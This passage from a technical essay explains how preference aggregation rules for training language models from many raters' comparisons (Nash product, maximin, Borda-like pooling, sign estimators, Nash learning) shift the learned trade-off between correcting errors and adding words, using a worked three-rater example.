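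The first rater is better off with the baseline answer than with a correction that adds more than 100 words. The Nash product is meant for options that leave everyone at least as well off as the baseline, so this rater can veto such a correction. A worse baseline would remove the veto but also change the group's rate.

Maximin, the rule of favouring whoever is worst off, requires comparable utility levels instead of comparable units. Suppose the developer gives all three raters a utility of zero for the answer with the error and measures utility in hundreds of words. After a correction, the rater with k = 1 has gained least and is the worst off, so the group's rate is 100 words per error. If the developer instead sets everyone's zero at a perfect answer, the rater with k = 9 has lost most and is the worst off while any error remains, so the rate is 900 words per error. Moving the zero point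 takes the group's rate from one end of the Pareto range to the other, and comparisons between answers cannot determine which zero point is right.

### What a common unit requires

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, give a general account of scales like these. They call utilities comparable if some well-defined change to the options raises everyone's utility by the same amount, wherever it starts. If φₜ(x) is option x with t units of the change added, the condition is

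uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t for every rater i.

When length is the numeraire, the change is cutting 100t words. The definition also covers changes that involve several goods or depend on the starting option. We must be able to describe the change without mentioning anyone's preferences, just as we can describe a metre without mentioning the people we measure.

Suppose the unit of utility is a fixed change that corrects *a* errors and cuts *b* hundred words. Rater *i* values this change at *ak*ᵢ + *b* hundred words, and dividing each rater's utility by that rater's value for the change puts the three utilities on a common scale. The table gives the group's rate for six choices of unit, each of which all three raters consider an improvement.

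| One unit | Group rate, in words per error |
|---|---|
| Correct one error and add 90 words | 117 |
| Correct one error | 186 |
| Correct one error and cut 200 words | 245 |
| Correct one error and cut 1,000 words | 322 |
| Cut 100 words | 400 |
| Cut 1,000 words and add one error | 757 |

Range scaling, which uses the change from the worst answer to the best as its unit, gives the rates of 245 and 322. Other combinations of errors and words can give any rate strictly between 100 and 900.

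The condition excludes some sets of weights. Suppose the developer weights the three raters' padding by 4, 1 and 1, which gives a rate of 250 words. A common unit would need to satisfy 4(a + b) = 1, 2a + b = 1 and 9a + b = 1. The last two equations give a = 0 and b = 1, but then a cut of a hundred words is worth 4 to the first rater instead of 1, so no common unit exists for these utilities. Raw Bradley-Terry rewards from raters who differ in consistency usually fail in the same way, as with choice scales of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. But another set of weights that meets the condition also gives 250 words, so the condition can exclude a scaling without excluding the rate it produces.

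Caradonna and Raines state the test using each person's gradient, the rates at which that person's utility rises with each good. Apart from some irregular cases, a common unit exists exactly when no weighted sum of the gradients, with weights adding up to 1, equals zero at any option. The weights may be negative, so the test is stricter than requiring that some change benefit everyone.

They then prove that a planner who accepts four conditions must add comparable utilities with equal weights. The planner's ranking may depend on differences in utility but not on levels. The ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities for those two. An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. Swapping utility functions between people must not change the ranking. These are Arrow's conditions adapted to comparable utilities, which provide enough extra information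 to avoid his impossibility result.

The proof assumes the utilities' unit is already fixed. Range scaling changes the unit whenever the longest available answer changes, so the proof doesn't cover it, and the reversal with the 1,000-word answers can still occur.

Several well-known theories turn out to differ only in their unit. Caradonna and Raines consider gambles over a fixed list of prizes, where everyone agrees which prize is best and which is worst. They take three kinds of change as the unit:

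- Moving a fixed amount of probability from some prizes to others gives Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. The weights depend on which prizes gain and lose probability.
- Moving probability from the worst prize to the best gives relative utilitarianism, which is range scaling followed by a sum.
- Multiplying a gamble's distance from the worst prize by a fixed factor gives the Nash product.

The Nash product fits because adding the logarithms of gains is equivalent to multiplying the gains. In the Panama example, doubling both the errors corrected and the words added doubles every rater's gain over the baseline, which raises the logarithm of each gain by the same amount. For groups with sufficiently varied preferences over gambles, the only other common units combine a shift of probability with a change of distance.

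Caradonna and Raines's theory answers an old complaint that adding von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities is arbitrary. It shows that these utilities and their logarithms, suitably scaled, are among the few choices that can share a unit. But it doesn't determine which unit a developer should use. Caradonna and Raines accept that several units can be equally justifiable, and they don't claim that one unit feels the same to everyone. Their theory shows when a planner can consistently treat utilities as having a common unit, but not that the resulting comparisons between people are true.

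Using the same currency for everyone doesn't guarantee a common unit either. In one of their examples, three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 consume two goods in different proportions, and a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. The researchers measure each household's utility by the money it would need at fixed reference prices to be equally well off. Adding these amounts gives a loss of 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, which favours the second tax. The amounts fail the test, but their logarithms pass it, with a proportional increase in both goods as the unit. The logarithms give losses of 0.65 and 0.88, which favour the first tax. Part of the reversal occurs because the logarithm counts a 1% gain equally for every household, while adding the amounts gives more weight to a 1% gain for the household with twice the income.

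Some groups have no common unit. For example, if one rater cares only about making answers longer and another only about making them shorter, no change is an improvement for both.

### Learning the rewards from labelled comparisons

All these methods assume that the developer knows each rater's utilities. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies how to learn these utilities from a fixed set of comparisons, each labelled with the party that made it. A party can be one person or a group with several raters.

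They illustrate the need for labels with two equally large parties and three options. The first party gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Without labels, every pair of options splits evenly, so the data can't distinguish the compromise B from the extremes. With a separate reward function for each party, both maximin and the Nash product choose B over A and C. The plain sum is 1 for every option, so labels alone would not lead a utilitarian to choose B. The parties' interests are exactly opposed, so these utilities have no common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense, and the choice of B depends on treating a reward of 1/2 as equally good for both parties. (Tossing a coin between A and C would also give each party an average of 1/2, but this part of the analysis considers only policies that give one response to each prompt.)

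Learning a separate function for each party takes more data than learning one for everybody. To need less data, Zhong and colleagues assume that the parties differ in only a few ways. Each response has d known features, and a party's reward is a weighted sum of them. All the parties' weights lie in a shared space with r dimensions, where r is much smaller than d. The algorithm learns this space from everyone's comparisons, and it learns each party's position in the space mostly from that party's own comparisons.

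With d features, r shared dimensions and n comparisons from each of M parties, the squared error of a party's estimated reward is at most of the order of (r² + dr²/M) / n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Estimating each party's reward separately gives d / n. With 1,000 features, three shared dimensions and 100 parties, the numerators are 99 and 1,000, so sharing could reduce the comparisons needed from each party roughly tenfold. With only three parties, the first numerator would be about 3,000, and the bound would show no saving. The method also evaluates each policy under the least favourable rewards compatible with the data, which guards against choosing a policy because its reward was overestimated.

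The Nash product needs positive rewards, so Zhong and colleagues add the same constant, C₀, to every reward. The constant doesn't affect the predicted comparisons, but they note that it can change which policy is best. Suppose all three raters have s = 1, and we measure the rate at the corrected answer with no extra words.

| Constant added | Group rate, in words per error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 186 |
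| 10 | 322 |
| 100 | 388 |

Adding a large constant to each gain makes the gains nearly equal in proportion, so maximizing the Nash product is almost the same as maximizing the sum. Here, adding 10 has the same effect as using an uncorrected answer with 1,000 extra words as the baseline.

The shared constant also makes the rate depend on each rater's unit again. If the first rater chose twice as consistently, with s = 2, the rate at a constant of 10 would fall from 322 to 267. The rate under the Nash product is unaffected by individual rescaling only if the baseline is the same actual answer for everyone, so that the baseline's utility is rescaled along with those of the other answers.

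The reward formula also assumes that a response whose features are all zero is equally good for every party, since each party's reward for it is C₀. Under maximin, choosing different features, or measuring them from a different zero point, could therefore change which party counts as worst off.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, also uses the maximin rule, but it learns a mixture of several reward functions from people whose group membership is hidden, rather than starting with labelled parties. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person would still help. If raters choose a correction half the time, everyone may be undecided, or half of them may always choose it. Repeated choices by the same people would distinguish the two cases.

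### Rules between the average and the minimum

Developers who find the plain average too harsh on some raters and maximin too extreme can choose something in between. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of rules with one parameter, α:

R = (1/α) ln( (1/N) Σ exp(αrᵢ) ),

where N is the number of raters. At α = 0 the formula becomes the average. As α falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum, and as α rises it approaches the maximum.

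For a small change, rater i's rate has a weight of sᵢ exp(αrᵢ). With s = 1 for all three raters, the group's rate at the corrected answer with no extra words is 127 words per error for α = −1, 291 for α = −0.1, 400 for α = 0 and 899 for α = 1. Adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change the group's rate, but doubling all rewards affects it in the same way as doubling α. If all three raters became twice as consistent, the rate at α = −0.1 would fall from 291 to 220, even though no rater's indifference point had changed.

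The rules of Zhong and colleagues belong to a different family, the p-means, which raise the rewards to a power p, average them, and raise the result to the power 1/p. Setting p = 1 gives the average, p = 0 the Nash product, and p = −∞ the minimum. Doubling all the rewards changes no decision under these rules, but adding a constant to them can. Park and colleagues point out this contrast between the two families. Bradley-Terry data don't determine a common zero, and they determine a unit only with an assumption about noise, so each family depends on something the data don't determine.

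In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note that a small change in p can lead to a very different policy. They therefore compute a short list of policies such that, for every p up to 1, some policy on the list achieves at least a chosen fraction of the best possible welfare. For a health programme with a limited budget for contacting patients, three policies were enough to guarantee 60% of that welfare. The policies favoured different age and education groups, so staff could compare their effects on people instead of debating p.

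The zero point matters here too, because the guaranteed limit on the length of the list is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards. If rewards run from 1 to 9, adding 10 to all of them reduces this ratio from 9 to 1.7 and cuts the limit to about a quarter of its original value. The list gets shorter because the added constant makes the different rules agree more, even though it doesn't change any rater's comparisons.

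A developer also has to decide whether to combine the raters' rewards for each response or only after averaging over many responses. Suppose two raters give response A rewards of 3 and 1, response B rewards of 1 and 3, and response C rewards of 1.8 each. Alternating between A and B gives each rater an average of 2, so maximin applied to the averages ranks alternating above always giving C. Applied to each response, maximin ranks C highest, because the lower reward is 1.8 for C and 1 for both A and B. Kim and colleagues recommend combining rewards for each response when the result of a single run matters most, and combining the averages when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. Zhong and colleagues apply their rules to the averages, while Park and colleagues apply theirs to individual outputs.

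Park and colleagues tested separate reward functions on comparisons of Reddit summaries labeled with worker IDs, using 5,373 comparisons from each of the five workers who had made the most. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both a version with a function for each worker and a version with two clusters of workers predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single reward function did. This is evidence that the workers differed in lasting ways, but few raters in ordinary datasets supply thousands of comparisons. To test the aggregation rules, they combined three separate rewards for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, rather than the workers' reward functions. They reported sample outputs from this test but did not measure how satisfied different people would be.

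Combining separate functions also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. In another example from Park and colleagues, raters report how often a model should give each of two answers. One rater wants the first answer 60% of the time and everyone else wants it 20% of the time. The rule takes the lowest percentage reported for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. If the lone rater claims to want 87%, the first answer gets about 60%, the share that rater wanted. Park and colleagues show that charging raters for the effect of their reports on others can make honesty the best strategy, though this requires an organisation that can impose the charges.

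### Ranking policies by volume

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid adding rewards across people. They argue that because a positive affine transformation of a person's reward function does not change that person's behaviour, it should not affect the result of combining people's reward functions either. Voting rules meet this requirement because they use only each person's ranking of the policies.

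The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations a system can face, so Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead of counting policies. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible frequencies form a geometric shape called the state-action occupancy polytope. A policy's rank for one person is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies that person likes less. Adding these ranks across people gives a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it.

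In a simplified version with the three raters, the possible policies fill a rectangle, from zero to one error corrected and from 0 to 200 extra words on average. For the policy at the centre, ten more words per answer lower its rank by about 5 percentage points for the raters with k = 1 and k = 2, and by 1.1 points for the rater with k = 9. These drops act as the weights, and the group's rate at the centre is 225 words per error. Doubling one rater's utilities doesn't change this rate. But if the rectangle extends to 1,000 words, the drops at its centre are equal and the rate is 400. The group's rate therefore no longer depends on each rater's unit, but it still depends on the available options, as it did with range scaling.

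Rules based on volumes can also protect minorities. Under the proportional veto core, a given share of the people can veto the same share of the policies. For example, if 60% of the people all prefer the same 40% of the policies to some other policy, they can block that policy. Another rule, quantile fairness, is meant to select a policy that ranks high for every person. Alamdari and colleagues found its results especially appealing in their experiments on fairness.

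The method needs detailed information about each person. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the developer knows everyone's reward function accurately, up to a positive affine transformation. Learning a reward function this accurately requires many observations of the same person's choices or behaviour. They also prove that some of the voting rules are computationally intractable in general, and they use integer programming to compute the results in practice.

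### Measuring what a model does for each rater

The weights in a sum of raters' reward functions are a poor guide to who gains and who loses once a model is in use. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, define a model's impact as its average effect on each quality, compared with choosing at random between each pair of options. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the qualities, their gain from the model is the sum of its impacts on the qualities, each multiplied by that person's weight on the quality.

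Suppose a deployed model faces two kinds of choice equally often. Correcting an error adds 150 words in one and 500 in the other. A model that chooses at random corrects half the errors and adds 162.5 words on average. A model that makes only the 150-word corrections also corrects half the errors, but adds 75 words on average. Its impact is no change in errors and 87.5 fewer words, so every rater gains the equivalent of saving 87.5 words. The table compares this policy with the other two consistent policies.

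| Corrections made | Gain for k = 1 | Gain for k = 2 | Gain for k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112.5 | 62.5 | −287.5 |
| 150-word only | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Both | −112.5 | −62.5 | 287.5 |

With length as the numeraire, the middle policy has the largest total. If padding for the rater with k = 9 counted four times as much as padding for the others, the group's rate would be 650 words, and making both corrections would have the largest weighted total. Two raters would then be worse off than under random choice.

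Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the set of achievable impacts is convex, so maximising a weighted sum over it is a linear problem, and a developer can add limits on the harm to any person or group. A rule that nobody may do worse than under random choice would exclude making both corrections here. A developer can check this rule without comparing raters, since whether a rater gains or loses doesn't depend on the rater's unit. Using a weighted sum to choose the best policy among those that satisfy the rule does require comparing raters, and the framework takes the weights as given.

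The researchers illustrate the effects of such rules with human preferences about kidney allocation, food donation, language model responses, and trolley problems, in which people decide whom an accident should spare. Calculating each person's gain requires that person's utility function, so each comparison must be labeled with the rater who made it. Group labels are enough to limit the average harm to a group.

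The framework also covers procedures in which nobody can benefit from lying about their preferences. One is to vote separately on each kind of choice. In the example, a majority accepts the 150-word correction and rejects the 500-word one, so the result is the middle policy. Another is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows that rater's preferences throughout. Each of the three policies in the table is one rater's favourite, so the expected gain is the average of the three rows, or about 29 words for every rater, a third of the gain from voting.

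Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the expected impact of random dictatorship. In the example, the model would make the 150-word correction two times in three and the 500-word correction one time in three. If the raters choose without error and each supplies the same share of the comparisons for both kinds of choice, the combined data will have the same frequencies, so a developer could learn them without knowing who made which comparison.

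## Combining raters' comparisons in one model

Most developers don't fit a separate reward function for each rater. They pool the comparisons, fitting one reward model as if a single person had made every choice. Suppose each of the three raters judges the same offer, a corrected answer that is w hundred words longer than the short one. If all three have the same choice scale s, the corrected answer wins in the pooled data with probability

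P = [σ(s(1 − w)) + σ(s(2 − w)) + σ(s(9 − w))] / 3.

The pooled indifference point is the length at which P is 50%. It depends on s.

| Choice scale of all three raters | Pooled indifference point, in words per error |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 384 |
| 0.5 | 343 |
| 1 | 266 |
| 2 | 218 |
| 4 | 202 |

When choices are very noisy, the logistic function is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, so averaging probabilities is almost the same as averaging utilities, and the pooled rate approaches the mean of the three rates, 400 words. When choices have almost no noise, each rater effectively casts one vote, and the pooled rate approaches the median, 200 words. The pooled rate therefore depends on the choice scale, even though each rater's own rate does not.

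Correcting two errors instead of one, for twice as many words, has the same effect as doubling s, because it doubles every difference in utility. Raters with s = 1 therefore split evenly at 266 words per error when the offer corrects one error and at 218 when it corrects two. Although each rater has a constant exchange rate, the pooled rate depends on the size of the trade, so no reward of the form ke − w fits the pooled choices exactly.

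### Borda scores

With more than two answers, the pooled rewards also depend on which answers the developer shows to raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores, the share of its comparisons that each response wins. To see why, give every response its own reward, and let D(y) be the probability that the developer samples y as an opponent. Training minimises the loss when the predicted share of wins matches the actual share for every response x:

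Σ D(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ D(y) P(x beats y).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of x. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. A real reward model computes rewards from features that responses share, so it follows the Borda ranking only approximately.

The choice of which answers to compare can reverse the trade-off a reward model learns. With s = 1, the three raters pick the short answer over a corrected answer that is 300 words longer 54% of the time. Suppose the developer adds a third answer, also corrected but 600 words longer than the short one. The 300-word correction beats it 95% of the time, because all three raters dislike padding. The short answer beats it 67% of the time, because the rater with k = 9 nearly always prefers the correct date. If the developer samples all three pairs equally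 often, the 300-word correction wins 71% of its comparisons and the short answer wins 61%. The reward model then scores the 300-word correction higher, although the raters choose the short answer more often when they compare the two directly. The reversal happens once the longest answer makes up more than 12% of the sample.

Including other opponents can shift the ranking in the opposite direction. A correction that adds 250 words beats the short answer 52% of the time, but it ranks below the short answer if more than about a third of the sampled answers have the error and 300 words of padding. More data would not help in either case, because the win rates are already exact.

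Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to direct preference optimization (DPO). In one of their examples, raising the share of one response in the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of two others DPO prefers. In another, three equally common types of user value summaries by length. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries both have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda score. It beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, because a narrow preference wins almost as many comparisons as a strong one.

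The same thing can happen with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for three political groups from 5,101 respondents' answers to a Pew Research Center question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The neighbouring, milder option had the highest Borda score, but a modest change in how alternatives were sampled changed which option scored highest on that measure.

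### Why decisive raters count for less

The Borda score says how pooling ranks responses but not how much weight each rater gets. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive the weights for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Let θᵢ be rater i's list of feature weights, which in our example is (sᵢkᵢ, −sᵢ), and let X be the difference in features between two responses. The pooled estimate θ̂ satisfies

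average of σ(X·θ̂)X = average of σ(X·θᵢ)X,

where the left-hand average is over pairs and the right-hand one is over pairs and raters.

If X follows a normal distribution centred on zero, a result called Stein's lemma applies. It says that the average of g(X)X equals the covariance matrix of X times the average gradient of g. The gradient of σ(X·θ) is σ′(X·θ)θ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The covariance matrix appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

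θ̂ ∝ average of ωᵢθᵢ, with ωᵢ = average of σ′(X·θᵢ) over pairs.

The slope equals p(1 − p), where p is the rater's probability of picking the first response, so it is largest when p = 1/2. Pooling therefore gives more weight to raters who are more often close to indifferent.

Suppose all three raters have s = 1, and differences in errors and in hundreds of words are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. (Error counts can't be normal, but this simplifies the arithmetic.) The weights ωᵢ are about 0.18 for k = 1, 0.14 for k = 2 and 0.04 for k = 9. The rater with k = 9 hesitates least, because a difference in errors usually decides the choice. The pooled rate is 233 words per error, compared with 400 for the average of the utilities. If length varied three times as much, the pooled rate would be 271.

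For normally distributed features, ωᵢ shrinks in proportion as a rater's utilities grow, so the product ωᵢθᵢ levels off. Aouad and colleagues' further claim, that raters who are certain enough drop out of the estimate altogether, is therefore too strong in this case. Doubling the choice scale of the rater with k = 9 would double that rater's weight in the average utility but raise it by only about 1.5% in the pooled fit. In the limit where every rater chooses without noise, pooling divides each rater's utility by its standard deviation over the sampled pairs. This is the variance scaling of the previous section, so a developer who pools compares raters this way without having chosen to.

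The cap on influence can be costly when a few people have much at stake. In a two-type case based on one from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 3. The average is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so a utilitarian would reject the option. It still wins

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 52.6%

of the choices, and the pooled model gives it a positive reward of 0.10. The result would be the same if the minority lost 100, because the majority alone supplies 51.2% of the choices in the option's favour.

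### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the loss function. The usual loss trains the reward model to match the probability of each choice. Their sign estimator instead minimizes how often the reward ranks the chosen response lower, regardless of how much lower, so training favors agreement with the more common choice on every pair.

Fitting one model to the pooled comparisons recovers the average utility's ranking if individual utilities are symmetric around the average. Suppose two responses have the same average utility. By symmetry, for every rater who picks one of them with probability p, there is another who picks it with probability 1 − p, so the pooled choices split evenly. Raising one response's utility by the same amount for every rater makes each of them more likely to pick it, so its share rises above 50%. The pooled majority therefore favours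 the response with the higher average utility. If the reward is linear and the pairs are varied enough, the estimator recovers the average weights up to a positive factor, which is enough to determine an exchange rate.

The three raters violate the assumption because their rates differ from the mean by −3, −2 and +5, which is not symmetric. At 300 extra words, the average utility is higher for the correction, but the raters choose it only 46% of the time, so the sign estimator picks the short answer. If their rates were 1, 4 and 7, the pooled choices would split evenly at 400 words for any s. Economists often assume normally distributed tastes, which are symmetric, but tastes are skewed in a group where a few people care intensely about accuracy.

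The new loss is also harder to optimize because it is flat almost everywhere, which leaves ordinary training without a useful gradient. The researchers therefore replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they gradually steepen. They prove that the angle between the estimated and true weights shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a correctly specified logistic regression.

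A test of the estimator used 200 simulated people and 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4o-mini simulated the people from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle was 41°, compared with 63° under the standard loss, and the reward disagreed with the average utility on 8% of pairs, compared with about 12%. The estimator did better even though the simulated tastes were not symmetric. An algorithm that sorted people into two clusters also beat the standard loss, but by less, and it did worse with three or five clusters.

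The angles exaggerate the practical difference. If answers differed equally in all directions, an angle of 63° would produce disagreement on 35% of pairs. Much of the error must therefore lie in directions along which real answers rarely differ. The test is also weak evidence about actual raters, because one language model generated all the preferences.

### How much utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad such errors can get. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. The probability that a user picks one response over another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with utilities multiplied by a number β. Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature, although higher values mean more decisive choices. At β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

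They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is about 2.53 at β = 5.

A population close to the worst case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 1% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 99% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.004. The minority almost always picks the special response, and the majority picks it slightly less than half the time. Overall, every pair of responses splits evenly, so the data cannot identify the special one. A method choosing among very many responses will almost certainly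 miss it, even though its average utility is 0.01 and the others average slightly under 0.004.

The formula is a ratio of two slopes. The logistic function rises by 0.25 per unit near indifference and by an average of about 0.099 per unit over the whole range from 0 to 5. Per unit of utility, small gains therefore move choices 2.53 times as much as the largest possible gain does.

In this example, a distortion of 2.53 corresponds to a loss of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is large because both averages are close to zero, and choices between responses don't determine where zero is. The framework also puts everyone's utility on one scale and gives everyone the same β, which treats noise as a common unit between people. Its "average utility" therefore already relies on the comparison between people's utilities that ordinal methods are meant to avoid.

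Standard training has higher distortion than the unavoidable minimum. When there is no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, training puts all the probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 at β = 5, and grows at least in proportion to β when β is large.

Developers normally keep the trained model close to the starting model, which can make matters much worse. For example, with β = 5, a 97% majority might value responses A, B and C at 0.2, 0 and 1, and a 3% minority at 0, 1 and 0. If the developer samples C 99% of the time, nearly all comparisons of A or B are against C. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, because of the minority, while A wins only 3.2%, so training gives B a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never produces C, and the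 penalty for moving away from that model keeps C rare, the trained model favors B, with an average utility of 0.03, over A, with 0.194.

That is a loss by a factor of 6.5, and Gölz and colleagues show that such losses can grow exponentially with β. If the developer can sample the two responses in a pair jointly rather than independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large at any β. The proof of exponential growth uses a case where the responses raters compared differ greatly from those the starting model gives. They do not establish how large the distortion can get when the two match.

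Leaderboards for language models have a similar problem. Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley-Terry model to the choices of users with different tasks and tastes, and it samples new and highly ranked models more often. Changing which models are compared could therefore change their ranking, even if nobody's opinion of them changed.

### Nash learning and lotteries over responses

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues, uses no reward function. It treats alignment as a game in which each of two players chooses a probability distribution over responses. A user compares one response drawn from each distribution, and a player's payoff is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The method trains a model towards the equilibrium, a distribution that no other distribution beats on average. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. Training also keeps both players'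 distributions close to the starting model's.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee when each user supplies one comparison. The guarantee holds however the developer samples the pairs and however tight the limit on movement from the starting model. The proof takes three steps:

1. The equilibrium distribution wins at least half the time against every permitted distribution, including the one with the highest average utility.
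2. A win rate of at least half limits how far the equilibrium's average utility can fall below its opponent's, because the slope of the logistic function varies only between known bounds.
3. That limit is the ratio of slopes above, 2.53 at β = 5.

Standard training lacks this protection because its reward summarises how each response did against the sampled opponents, while the equilibrium accounts for every permitted opponent.

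With two responses to choose from and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lottery puts all its probability on the more popular one. For the Panama answers, it switches from the corrected answer to the short one at 266 words, the same point as with pooling. With more responses, there may be no exchange rate. In the earlier editing example, correcting one error, adding three sources and cutting 700 words form a cycle, each beating one of the others by two votes to one. The equilibrium gives each edit a probability of one third. These probabilities set how often to use each edit. They don't imply that correcting one error is worth as much as adding three sources or cutting 700 words, since no pair of these edits splits the raters evenly.

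The probabilities are just as uninformative when there is no cycle. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery gives it probability 1 and the rest 0, which doesn't show which of the rest is better or how many words an error is worth. This may not matter to a developer who wants a policy that users will seldom reject, but a developer who wants to report an indifference point has to estimate it separately.

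### What rater labels add

The two-type case shows that pooling comparisons loses information about average utility. There, the option wins 52.6% of choices even though its average utility is −0.2. It would win the same share if every user gained 0.10 from it, so with one anonymous comparison from each user, the two populations produce identical data. Shirali and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

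Asking each person twice helps distinguish the two populations. If each user's two choices are independent, the share who pick the option both times is 37.5% with two types and 27.7% if everyone is alike. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons from the same user to correct DPO. The correction is approximate because two answers per user are only enough to estimate roughly how much users differ, not the full pattern. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats per user and task a developer needs to rank models by average utility.

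If every type of user judges every pair, a developer can learn the average exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater's odds of picking the corrected answer are exp(Δ), where Δ is the difference in utility. If raters choose independently, the odds that they all pick the corrected answer, rather than all picking the short one, are the product of their individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of their utility differences. With s = 1 and 300 extra words, the three differences are −2, −1 and 6, which sum to 3 and average 1. Unanimous verdicts for the correction then outnumber those for the short answer by 20 to 1. The two are equally likely at exactly 400 words, the rate that maximises the average utility on this scale.

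This approach wastes a great deal of data, because the three raters agree on only 3.4% of such offers. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss for training the model directly can use the comparisons on which types disagree and still yield the right policy in the limit. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train separate reward models and then combine them, which takes more compute and storage.

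Their argument for the average is also relevant to the choice of a rule. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, possibly plus a constant, gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. Maximin and the Nash product fail this test because comparisons don't determine each type's zero point. The proof doesn't establish that the weights should be equal, and it relies on the assumed noise to fix each type's unit.

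Other records can help when repeated judgments are too expensive. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents a method intended to learn the average difference in utility from choices and decision times. In the evidence-accumulation model from the section on single raters, users who lose 3 from the option would take about 65% as long to decide as users who gain 1, so a fast rejection suggests a large loss. The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious. Rankings may also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of rater and that this requires rankings of at least three responses. A ranking of three responses links several comparisons to one person, unlike single anonymous choices.

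### When a pooled reward overrules everyone

Pooling can also produce an exchange rate outside the Pareto range. Suppose s = 1 and the developer offers the three raters only corrections that add 400 or 700 words, each equally often. They pick the corrected answer 38.7% of the time at 400 words and 29.7% at 700. These shares are close because two raters reject nearly everything at these lengths and the third accepts nearly everything. A linear reward that fits both shares exactly has a weight of 0.074 on errors and −0.134 on each hundred words, so its exchange rate is about 56 words per error. It would therefore score an answer lower after a correction that adds 80 words, although all three raters would accept such a correction.

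Here the unanimous preference concerns an offer that the raters never saw, but a learned reward can contradict a unanimous preference even for pairs in the data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues about linear rewards fitted by minimising a convex loss, as in Bradley-Terry training. Such a reward can rank a response above one that every rater prefers, and it can contradict the majority even when the majority's choices are consistent. Ge and colleagues proposed a voting rule that avoids both failures if a linear reward can represent each rater's ranking, but the rule doesn't work by minimising a loss.

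Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When raters disagree about a comparison, a large reward gap in either direction raises the loss because it strongly contradicts some of them. This disagreement keeps the weights small, so training prioritizes comparisons that are common or that differ a lot in their features. It may misrank a pair of nearly identical responses, even if all raters agree on the order, because the error adds little to the loss.

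Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to principles rather than people, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the "voters". Unanimity is more plausible with two or three principles than with hundreds of raters, and a reward that violates it can score a response above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. They prove that the problem persists even when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or, under suitable limits on the parameters, a small neural network with one hidden layer.

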